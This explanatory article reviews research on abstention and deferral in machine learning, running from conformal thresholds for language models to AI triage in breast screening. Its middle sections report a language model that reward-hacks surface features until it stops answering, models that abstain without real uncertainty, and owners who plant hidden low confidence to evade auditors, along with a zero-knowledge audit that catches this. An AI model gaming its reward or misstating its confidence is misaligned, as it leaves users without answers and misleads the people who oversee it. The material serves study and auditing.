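Conformal methods choose a cut-off from labelled cases in a way that comes with a guarantee. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses one called conformal risk control to limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The operator takes n labelled questions and finds the lowest cut-off at which

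(number of wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the cut-off must leave at most 49 wrong answers. The expected error rate on a new question is then at most 5%, however inaccurate the confidence reports are. The guarantee requires the labelled and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties.

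*Pause and Reflect* notes that a system that always abstains also meets the limit. So does a system that answers only 10 questions in 100 and gets 5 of them wrong, even though half its answers are wrong. The limit can also conflict with Chow's rule. The invented model from the first section would get 2 questions in 100 wrong if it answered only its 0.95 group, and 6 if it also answered its 0.80 group. A 5% limit therefore makes it refuse the 0.80 questions, which are worth answering when the penalty is 3.

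Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, address needless abstention by adding a guarantee on how often the system answers. They prefer setting the abstention rule after training because retraining a model to admit ignorance can make it too cautious. In their experiments, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct.

None of these guarantees holds when the kind of question changes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its cut-offs on held-out questions but claims no conformal guarantee, partly for this reason. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets, so an operator who moves a model to a new task needs labelled cases from that task to set the threshold again.

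## Abstentions that do not come from uncertainty

A threshold set after training helps only if a missing answer reflects the model's low chance of being right. Models also abstain for other reasons, though the user sees the same missing answer in each case. Training may have rewarded text that contains no answer, the question may have offered "Unknown" as an option, or the system's owner may want it to look unsure about certain people.

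### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Abstention collapse comes from a reward that penalizes errors, but a model can also stop answering when its reward does not depend on the answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on yes-or-no legal questions in *Better Call Reward*, a paper from an ICML workshop on AI and law. They rewarded three surface features of its replies: number of citations, number of legal terms and length. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward was the same whether or not it did.

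| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The questions came from 16 legal tasks. The model answered less often on all of them, and on nine it no longer got any question right.

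Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal policy under such a reward. Two replies that are identical except that one ends with an answer earn the same reward, so the answer adds nothing. A model that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes" does worse, because that reply is short and contains no citations or legal terms. That reply earns about −1.1 on their scale, while the average reply in the second half of training earned about 1.0.

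This explains why short answers disappear, but not why the model left the answer out of its long replies, since a long reply earns the same reward with or without an answer. The likely reason is a limit on length. Replies were capped at 256 tokens (word pieces), but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than fits under the cap. By the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens, so an answer due at the end was often cut off. If the model had stopped early to make room for the answer, it would have lost part of its reward for length. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or just ran out of room. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

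The rise in accuracy from 55.6% to 65.7% only weakly suggests that the model could still answer as well as before and had just stopped doing so. The second figure is based on about 35 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on the answered ones fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one correct answer out of five). An earlier abstract by Sahoo and Shenk treated the rise as proof that the collapse was strategic, but their full paper, which reports a single training run of one model, calls it weak evidence.

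This failure could look like caution on a scored test. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, training raises the model's score per 100 questions from −70 to about −4, because the model was barely better than chance before training and should have abstained on most questions. But the reward did not depend on the model's chance of being right, and with a penalty of 1, the score falls from 10 to 3.5.

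Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward of w for a right answer and −w for a wrong one. Adding a right answer to a given text raises the reward for any positive w, but w must be above about 2 before a right answer alone earns more than a long reply without one. They also suggest penalizing every reply that lacks an answer. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it would equally penalize an honest "I don't know". Asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length below the limit would avoid that side effect.

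Their warning signal failed. They designed a score for how lawyerly a reply looks, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every reply scored near the maximum. They conclude that a measure meant to detect this kind of failure must not share features with the reward.

### An extra option in the question

The wording of a question can also produce abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on 1,000 logic questions, each of which listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. The models averaged 79.4% accuracy. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy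 fell to 59.5%. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the questions in one dataset, and its accuracy there fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. The same change lowered accuracy on four multiple-choice exams by only 1.2 percentage points.

The label on the abstention option had little effect on how often models chose it. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option to a different place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

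They then took the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got 66.1% right, while guessing would give 50%. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question or tosses a coin. If a is the share it knows, then

a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.661,

so a is about 0.32. On that assumption, about a third of the abstentions hid a known answer. But a model with a 0.66 chance of being right on every question would produce the same result. With a penalty of 1 it should answer all of them, and with a penalty of 3 it should answer none. Ling and colleagues did not state a penalty, so the 66.1% shows that abstaining cost right answers, but not which abstentions were mistakes.

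For each abstention, the models also had to say whether they couldn't answer the question themselves or nobody could. All of these questions had answers, but the models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Ling and colleagues call the effect abstention inflation and argue that models learn to imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that many of the abstentions are ordinary errors in logic. Both datasets also contain questions whose correct label is "Unknown", meaning that the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that picks this option may be answering that the premises are insufficient, in which case attributing the abstention to the question is consistent, though wrong. A model that recognizes this kind of logic problem might also treat any third word as the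 missing label, which would explain "Cerulean". Removing the option reveals that the premises do settle the conclusion, which makes the second attempt easier.

The models picked "Unknown" on 85.1% of the questions where it was correct, so they were not choosing it blindly. They also chose it more often when a proof needed more steps. Even so, treating every "Unknown" as a sign of low confidence will mislead an operator, because its frequency depends heavily on the kind of question.

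The evidence suggests that the habit comes from instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good replies. Ling and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B and measured how much the added option raised the log probability of the word "Unknown". By the last layer, it had risen by 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version, 5.4 in the version with no further training, and 0.6 in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the examples reward the same reply whether a question has no answer or is too hard, so the model never learns to tell the two cases apart.

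On one dataset, instruction tuning the smaller models of Google's Gemma 4 family raised false abstention by roughly one point for every point of accuracy gained. In the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the extra abstention nearly disappeared. The effect may therefore be weaker in leading models, which Ling and colleagues did not test.

For the questions that matter, their data do not support their further claim that a model's written reasoning keeps the right answer even when its final choice is "Unknown". A separate classifier given the reasoning behind the abstentions found the right label in 40.6% of cases and the opposite label in 37.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

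### Where the choice forms inside a model

If an abstention can be false in this way, a developer may want to examine the computation that produced it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary facts.

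A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block that processes each position separately. Every one of these components adds its output to a running total, and the model computes a score for each possible next word from the final total. Nguyen and colleagues define a margin just before the model writes its first word:

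margin = (highest score of a word that would start an answer) − (highest score of a word that would start an abstention).

A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The margin is the sum of one contribution from each component. If the early components contribute +5 and the late ones −2, the margin is +3 and the model answers, even though the late components pushed toward abstaining.

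To find the components that affect whether a model answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They first tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then, in separate runs, they added pressure to open or close every gate. The gates of irrelevant components followed the pressure. A component whose gate stayed open under pressure to close favors answering, and one whose gate stayed closed under pressure to open favors abstaining. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of the total.

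The components that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the model's tendency to answer. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components that favor answering by very large factors, the models almost never abstained on answerable questions. Amplifying the components that favor abstaining by the same factors did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

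Amplifying the components by smaller factors reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Without any change, the models abstained on 32.0% of answerable questions and answered 29.6% of unanswerable ones. Amplifying the components that favor answering reduced abstentions on answerable questions to 21.0% but raised answers to unanswerable ones to 41.8%. Amplifying those that favor abstaining raised the first rate to 41.5% and reduced the second to 19.7%.

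Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network that uses the circuit's separate contributions, rather than their sum, to decide whether to answer. It chose correctly on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the other figures imply, the share of those answered fell from 29.6% to about 24.5%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit was correct on only 69.4%, so the information was concentrated in the circuit. On two datasets it was not trained on, the original network still beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

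The models therefore held information about whether a question had an answer, but this information did not affect whether they abstained. This is a failure of sincerity as well as of calibration. But Nguyen and colleagues labelled questions by whether they had an answer, not by whether the model knew it. When a model abstains on an answerable question that it would have got wrong, they count this as a false abstention, even though it may be honest. A system that used their network would answer more of the answerable questions, but some of those extra answers would be wrong.

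### False uncertainty about chosen people

The false abstentions described so far were unintended, and Jones and colleagues found with ordinary classifiers that abstention can widen the gap between groups even when nobody intends harm. But a system's owner can also produce false uncertainty on purpose. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them openly, so its model reports low confidence about them, and the lender sends them into a long manual review that many will abandon.

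An owner can do this without making the model's answers less accurate, so an auditor who checks only accuracy will find nothing wrong. The table gives Rabanser and colleagues' results on four datasets. The last column is the gap between confidence and accuracy among cases where the model's confidence was close to the level the owner had chosen for the group.

| Task | Chosen group (share of cases) | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap at the chosen confidence |
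|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan (2.2%) | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married, in a professional job (8.4%) | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | White men (22.9%) | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Objects in images | Willow trees (1.0%) | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |

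Accuracy within the chosen groups also barely changed. In the loan data, it was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after, so the model predicted these applicants' outcomes at least as accurately as other people's.

### An audit that keeps the model secret

An auditor can detect the manipulation because the model is right more often than its stated confidence implies. She runs the model on a reference set of cases with known outcomes, sorts the cases into bands by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. The model fails if the gap in any band exceeds a tolerance agreed in advance.

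The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy looks smaller when the auditor's confidence band also includes cases where the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.6 for 100 applicants from the chosen group and is right for 94 of them. It also reports 0.6 for 200 other applicants and is right for 120, which matches its stated confidence. Its accuracy across the band is 214/300 = 0.71, so the gap is 0.11 instead of the 0.34 that the auditor would find in the chosen group alone.

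Checking each band is still more sensitive than checking the overall average. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an average calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03. After the manipulation, the loan and income models had average errors of 0.029 and 0.023, so both could pass at a tolerance of 0.03. Their gaps of 0.11 and 0.09 in the affected bands are easier to notice. But an honest model may also have a large gap in a band with few cases, and an auditor cannot tell from the suggested range for the average how large a gap to allow in a single band.

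The willow result may make detection look easier than it is. Willows are 1% of the images, so changing the model's confidence on them alone could move the average calibration error by at most 0.02. The error rose by 0.12, so the manipulation also changed the model's confidence on other images. Rabanser and colleagues also found that a milder reduction in confidence is harder to detect but less useful to the owner, because it separates the chosen group less cleanly from everyone else.

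A lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, who then can't be sure that the reported confidences came from it. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to a model, which fixes its parameters without disclosing them. It then proves that this model produced the confidence for every reference case, that each case went into the correct band, and that every gap is below the tolerance. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

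The proof of correct computation would not be enough without the calibration check. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can build false uncertainty into a model's parameters, so the model can compute its outputs correctly even when its confidence scores are too low.

The time and communication an audit needs depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, each reference case took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes for the loan model, and 0.73 seconds and 4.84 megabytes for the income model. The model that estimates age would need an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case. At these rates, the full reference set would take about an hour for the loan model, with 9,000 cases, but 18 days and 6 terabytes for the age model, with 4,741 photographs. An auditor could use more computers or fewer cases, but a smaller reference set contains fewer members of the group that matters.

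The audit cannot detect suppressed confidence in a group that the reference set omits. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the chosen group from the set, the signs of manipulation faded. With the whole group gone, the models' confidence still looked slightly too low, probably because the manipulation had spilled over to similar cases, but this was no longer a reliable sign. The group in the loan data would make up about 194 cases in a reference set of 9,000, but only about 4 in a set of 200. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect therefore needs a large and varied set. The audit is easier if the owner supplies the cases, but then the auditor has to trust the owner not to leave anyone out.

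A failed audit does not prove intent. Models often become miscalibrated by accident, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. The audit also tests only the model's confidence, not the cut-off the lender applies to it. A lender whose model passes can still set the cut-off so high that it turns away people whose applications the model judges accurately.

### Applicants who adjust their features

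The people a system judges can also respond to its abstention rule. A job seeker may add keywords to a résumé, and a spammer may reword a message to get past a filter. Researchers call this strategic classification. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study this setting when the decision-maker can abstain.

The paper's model is a game between a decision-maker and applicants. The decision-maker announces a classifier and an abstention rule. Each applicant then decides whether to change the features that the classifier sees, which lowers the applicant's payoff and does not affect whether the applicant is qualified. An applicant gains 1 if accepted and nothing if rejected or if the decision-maker abstains. The decision-maker loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each abstention.

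Two of their theorems are general. For a given classifier, the best abstention rule serves the decision-maker at least as well as never abstaining, because never abstaining is one of the available rules. And if the classifier accepts the applicants who are more likely to be qualified, the decision-maker should abstain at least as much as it would if applicants reported their features honestly.

Their worked example has a single score spread evenly from −2 to 2. Applicants with a score above 0 are qualified and the rest are not, so an applicant's true score leaves no uncertainty about whether they are qualified. The classifier accepts reported scores of 0 and above. Moving a distance d costs an applicant (d/K)², so nobody moves farther than K, where the cost equals the gain.

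Suppose K = 1 and c = 0.3. Without abstention, everyone with a true score between −1 and 0 reports a score of 0 and is wrongly accepted. They are a quarter of all applicants, so the average loss is 0.25. Now let the system abstain on all reported scores between −1 and 1. An applicant must report at least 1 to be accepted, and nobody with a true score below 0 can move that far. The system abstains on that same quarter of applicants and classifies everyone else correctly, so the average loss is 0.25 · 0.3 = 0.075.

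None of these abstentions comes from uncertainty. If applicants were honest, the system would classify every case correctly and never abstain. In the game, the people between −1 and 0 give up and report their true scores, so the system could correctly reject them. It abstains because the rule that keeps unqualified applicants from cheating requires abstaining on both sides of the line. By the standard of honest abstention, these are false abstentions, even though they serve a purpose.

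These abstentions are also unnecessary in this example. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, for scores the classifier would reject, the decision-maker loses nothing by using the rule that suits honest applicants. In this example, that rule rejects everyone who reports a score below 0 and abstains only between 0 and 1, which reduces the loss to zero. Raising the passing score to 1 would have the same effect without any abstention. Abstention helps in their setting partly because they assume the decision-maker cannot change the classifier.

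The deterrence harms qualified applicants. The half of them with true scores between 0 and 1 must now inflate their scores to 1 to be accepted, which on average uses up a third of what acceptance is worth to them. The decision-maker's loss does not include this harm, so a rule that is best for the decision-maker may be bad for the people it accepts.

As cheating gets easier, abstention at first helps the decision-maker more, then stops helping. It reduces the loss by 0.175 at K = 1 and by 0.35 at K = 2, but has no effect on the loss at K = 4. The table compares outcomes with and without the symmetric abstention rule at c = 0.3. The last two columns show how far unqualified people move their scores, averaged over all applicants.

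| Farthest affordable move, K | Loss without abstention | Loss with abstention | Cheating without abstention | Cheating with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Above 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.50 |

At K = 3, fewer unqualified people cheat than without abstention, but those who do must move their scores much farther, so total cheating rises. Above K = 4, every applicant can reach any score, and abstention no longer protects the decision-maker. A wide abstention band then only makes everyone move their scores farther to get the same decisions.

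## What triage and deferral achieve in medical screening

Unlike job or loan applicants, women who attend breast screening have no reason to alter the software's input. The main risk is that the software keeps a case from a radiologist who would have found the cancer. In many European programs, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If either finds it suspicious, they decide with colleagues whether to recall the woman for more tests. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) points out, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal exams.

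That figure also makes it easy for triage software to look accurate. A program that cleared exams at random would be right more than 99% of the time. A better measure is how many of the few cancers are among the exams the software clears.

### Three ways to choose what people read

In deferral by uncertainty, the software decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The exams that no person reads then include some that look clearly normal and some that look clearly cancerous. This is safe only if the software is rarely both confident and wrong.

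The ideal deferral rule compares the software's chance of being right with the person's, so the cases no person reads can include hard ones.

In triage by risk score, people give more attention to cases with a higher estimated chance of disease. If the software estimates a 98% chance of cancer, risk triage could send the exam to two radiologists, while deferral by uncertainty could let the software decide alone because the estimate is close to certain. The two designs lead to the same handling only at the low end of the scale, where a low estimated risk of cancer also means high confidence that the exam is normal.

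Some programs use a low risk score to drop one of the two radiologists who would otherwise read an exam, and others to drop both. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, calls the second arrangement gate-keeper triage and reports that studies of it removed between 20% and 70% of exams from human reading. A remaining radiologist may catch a cancer the software missed, but if nobody reads the exam, the woman will probably not learn of it until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

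Chow's rule gives the cancer risk below which software should clear an exam without anyone reading it. If missing a cancer does 5,000 times as much harm as correctly clearing a healthy woman does good, the software should clear an exam only when the probability that the woman is cancer-free exceeds 5,000/5,001, which is a cancer risk below about 1 in 5,000.

### Tests on past exams

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated deferring uncertain exams to radiologists, using exams from the German screening program. Their software gave each exam a score from 0 to 1 and classified exams below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For the rest, they used a radiologist's recorded decision. They chose the thresholds on validation data, setting the lower one so that 97% of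 cancers scored above it and the upper one so that 98% of normal exams scored below it. They tested the combination on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites not involved in developing the software.

The table gives these results and those for two other pairs of thresholds. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of normal exams classified as normal.

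| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Both, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

With the main pair of thresholds, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 (before rounding), and the software correctly triaged 63.0% of exams as normal. The software alone was less sensitive and less specific than a radiologist. It improved the combined result because it decided only the exams it was confident about, and on those it separated cancers from normal exams much better than it did overall.

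A lower threshold that 97% of cancers score above misses the other 3%. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that double reading would find. Clearing about 630 of the 1,000 exams would miss 0.18 cancers on average, or one for every 3,500 exams cleared. Clearing the same number at random would miss 3.8. The combination still found more cancers than a single radiologist because the upper threshold flagged some that the radiologist had missed.

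The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident call, including the wrong ones. Leibig and colleagues intended radiologists to make the final decision, and they argue that correcting the software's errors could only improve the results. But radiologists may also reject correct warnings, and the gain in sensitivity depends on those warnings.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, an add-on that Google researchers built to provide deferral by comparison for an existing diagnostic program. CoDoC doesn't need the images. It uses the program's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis from each past case, and a few hundred cases are typically enough. It then estimates whether the program or the clinician has been more accurate at each level of the score. In the article's example, CoDoC accepts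 the program's result when the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician when it is in between. This resembles deferral by uncertainty, but the clinicians' record determines where the deferred range begins and ends.

On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with the same false-negative rate, and it reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at the same false-negative rate with three of the five commercial programs tested, but not with the other two. CoDoC relies on the program's score alone, so it helps only when the program and the clinicians are each better on some cases and the score shows which.

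Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical" because CoDoC never directed a real patient's care. CoDoC's estimates of clinicians' accuracy also come from opinions recorded when clinicians read every case, not only those with mid-range AI scores.

In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) studied how many patients a trained system needs to defer. They trained 50 networks for each diagnosis. Another network received the 50 predictions and two measures of their uncertainty, then either gave a diagnosis or deferred. For comparison, they used Mozannar and Sontag's loss to train a single network to diagnose or defer.

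The system with uncertainty measures deferred fewer patients than the single network to reach the same accuracy score on the patients it kept. It deferred 36% instead of 69% for fluid around the lungs, 51% instead of 75% for a collapsed lung, and 38% instead of 55% for heart attacks diagnosed from hospital notes. Despite the matching scores, the single network was less safe because it detected only 42% of collapsed lungs among the patients it kept, compared with 85% for the other system.

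A simpler rule, which deferred a patient whenever the 50 networks disagreed enough, failed on the chest X-rays. The networks always agreed on the diagnosis, even when they were wrong, so the rule deferred no one. This is the main weakness of deferral by uncertainty, since nobody checks the patients whom the software misdiagnoses with high confidence.

The deferral rates would not apply in a hospital, because Liu and colleagues balanced their data between patients with and without each condition, gave every deferral the same penalty, and assumed in their overall scores that the experts were always right. To keep its error rate for fluid around the lungs at or below 1%, their system had to defer between 70% and 82% of patients.

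### What radiologists found in exams tagged normal

The German screening program then used a later version of Leibig and colleagues' software on real patients. The PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists still read every exam, but the software tagged exams as "normal" if it scored them as very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist judged an exam normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and prompted her to look again.

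Radiologists could choose, exam by exam, whether to use the viewer that displayed the AI software's results. Eisemann and colleagues assigned an exam to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. Some radiologists read the exams tagged normal in the new viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This made the AI group's exams less likely to show cancer, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

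They corrected for the bias by giving more weight to exams that were equally likely to be in either group, given their readers and the software's tag. After this adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Before the adjustment, the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4, so the finding that the software did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment being right.

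In their review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) warn that studies without randomization report larger and more precise gains in detection, the pattern confounding would produce. But their figures only partly support this, because the one randomized trial they include found a 29% increase in detection, larger than PRAIM's.

PRAIM's most direct evidence about triage comes from the 262,055 exams (56.7% of the total) that the software tagged as normal. People read these exams anyway, so the study shows some of what would have been missed if they had not.

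| Exams tagged normal | AI group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 tagged exams | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The 45 cancers amount to about one in 5,800 tagged exams, compared with one in 70 of the other exams. If nobody had read the tagged exams, the program would have missed 1.6% of the cancers it found, but 3,022 healthy women would have avoided a recall. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the main results on that assumption, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without the software, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower.

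The rate of cancers found among tagged exams was lower in the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the viewer that displayed the tag. The tag might have made radiologists less thorough, in which case the 20 cancers would be an undercount. But radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of tagged exams in the AI group than in the other group, which counts against that explanation. Chance or the way exams entered the groups could also account for the difference.

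PRAIM also tested whether radiologists accept the software's confident calls. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (48%), and the accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only follow-up will show whether any of the rejected warnings pointed to cancers.

### Why interval cancers are the real test

When radiologists recall a woman, further tests soon show whether she has cancer, but no further tests follow if the software clears an exam and no radiologist objects. The 45 cancers in PRAIM therefore include only those that a radiologist noticed, not tumors that both the software and the radiologists missed. Many of those missed tumors will appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one due.

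A higher detection rate does not show that the exams the software cleared were free of cancer. In PRAIM, the detection rate rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. The rate could rise because software helps radiologists find more of these early cancers, even if it also clears exams with tumors that are more dangerous.

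Leaving interval cancers out of a study can also make radiologists look much better at finding cancer. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, so two radiologists together had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and a single radiologist had 87.2%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography software in the UK, used 39 months of follow-up. The first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, and the software's was 54.1%. The two screening programs differ in other ways, but the length of follow-up probably explains much of the gap between 87.2% and 43.7%. Google's software also flagged the original exams of 25.0% of the women who later had interval cancers.

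Some tumors grow after the exam, so an interval cancer does not always mean that someone made a mistake. In a randomized trial, such tumors should be about equally common in both groups. A clear increase in interval cancers in the group with AI triage would therefore mean that screening with triage had missed more cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial made this comparison by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, the software scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to The Hospitalist, one radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists made the final decision, but Medical Xpress (2023) reported that they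 were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Two radiologists also read any exam the software could not score, which was 0.8% of exams in the trial's first analysis.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
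| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this standard. The result is still compatible with an increase of 18%, or about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women, so it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

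The improvement in sensitivity is less direct evidence about triage. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening out of all screen-detected and interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening and a third from having fewer interval cancers. Overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ.

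MASAI tested triage and detection support together. The marks on the images may have helped a single radiologist find cancers that would otherwise have required a second reader, so the trial cannot show how triage would perform alone. It also does not show that exams with low scores can go unread, since at least one radiologist read every exam.

### Trials of leaving exams unread

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared two strategies for reading screening exams. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied both strategies to each woman's exam. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, software alone classified low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

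The second strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate rose by 14.8%, and the trial did not show that recalls were no worse than with double reading. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, although it wrongly describes the increase as meeting the trial's standard. These rates imply about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. The increases in recalls and detection came from ordinary digital mammograms, and neither rate changed much with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

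The higher detection rate is a net figure. Radiologists who used the software on the remaining exams could have found enough extra cancers to outweigh any that the software cleared by mistake. Two radiologists also read every woman's exam in the ordinary way, which protected her from such mistakes. But because every exam went through both strategies, the trial cannot be used to compare their interval cancer rates, as MASAI was.

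GEMINI, a UK study of 10,889 women, simulated 17 ways of using AI while every woman received the usual double reading. In one of them, the software replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a recall was unnecessary. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would have reduced workload by 37% without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening found. A more aggressive version would have reduced workload by 44% and missed one cancer. Interval cancer results were not yet available. The software excluded about one exam in ten because it fell outside its intended use, so the savings do not apply to all women who attend screening.

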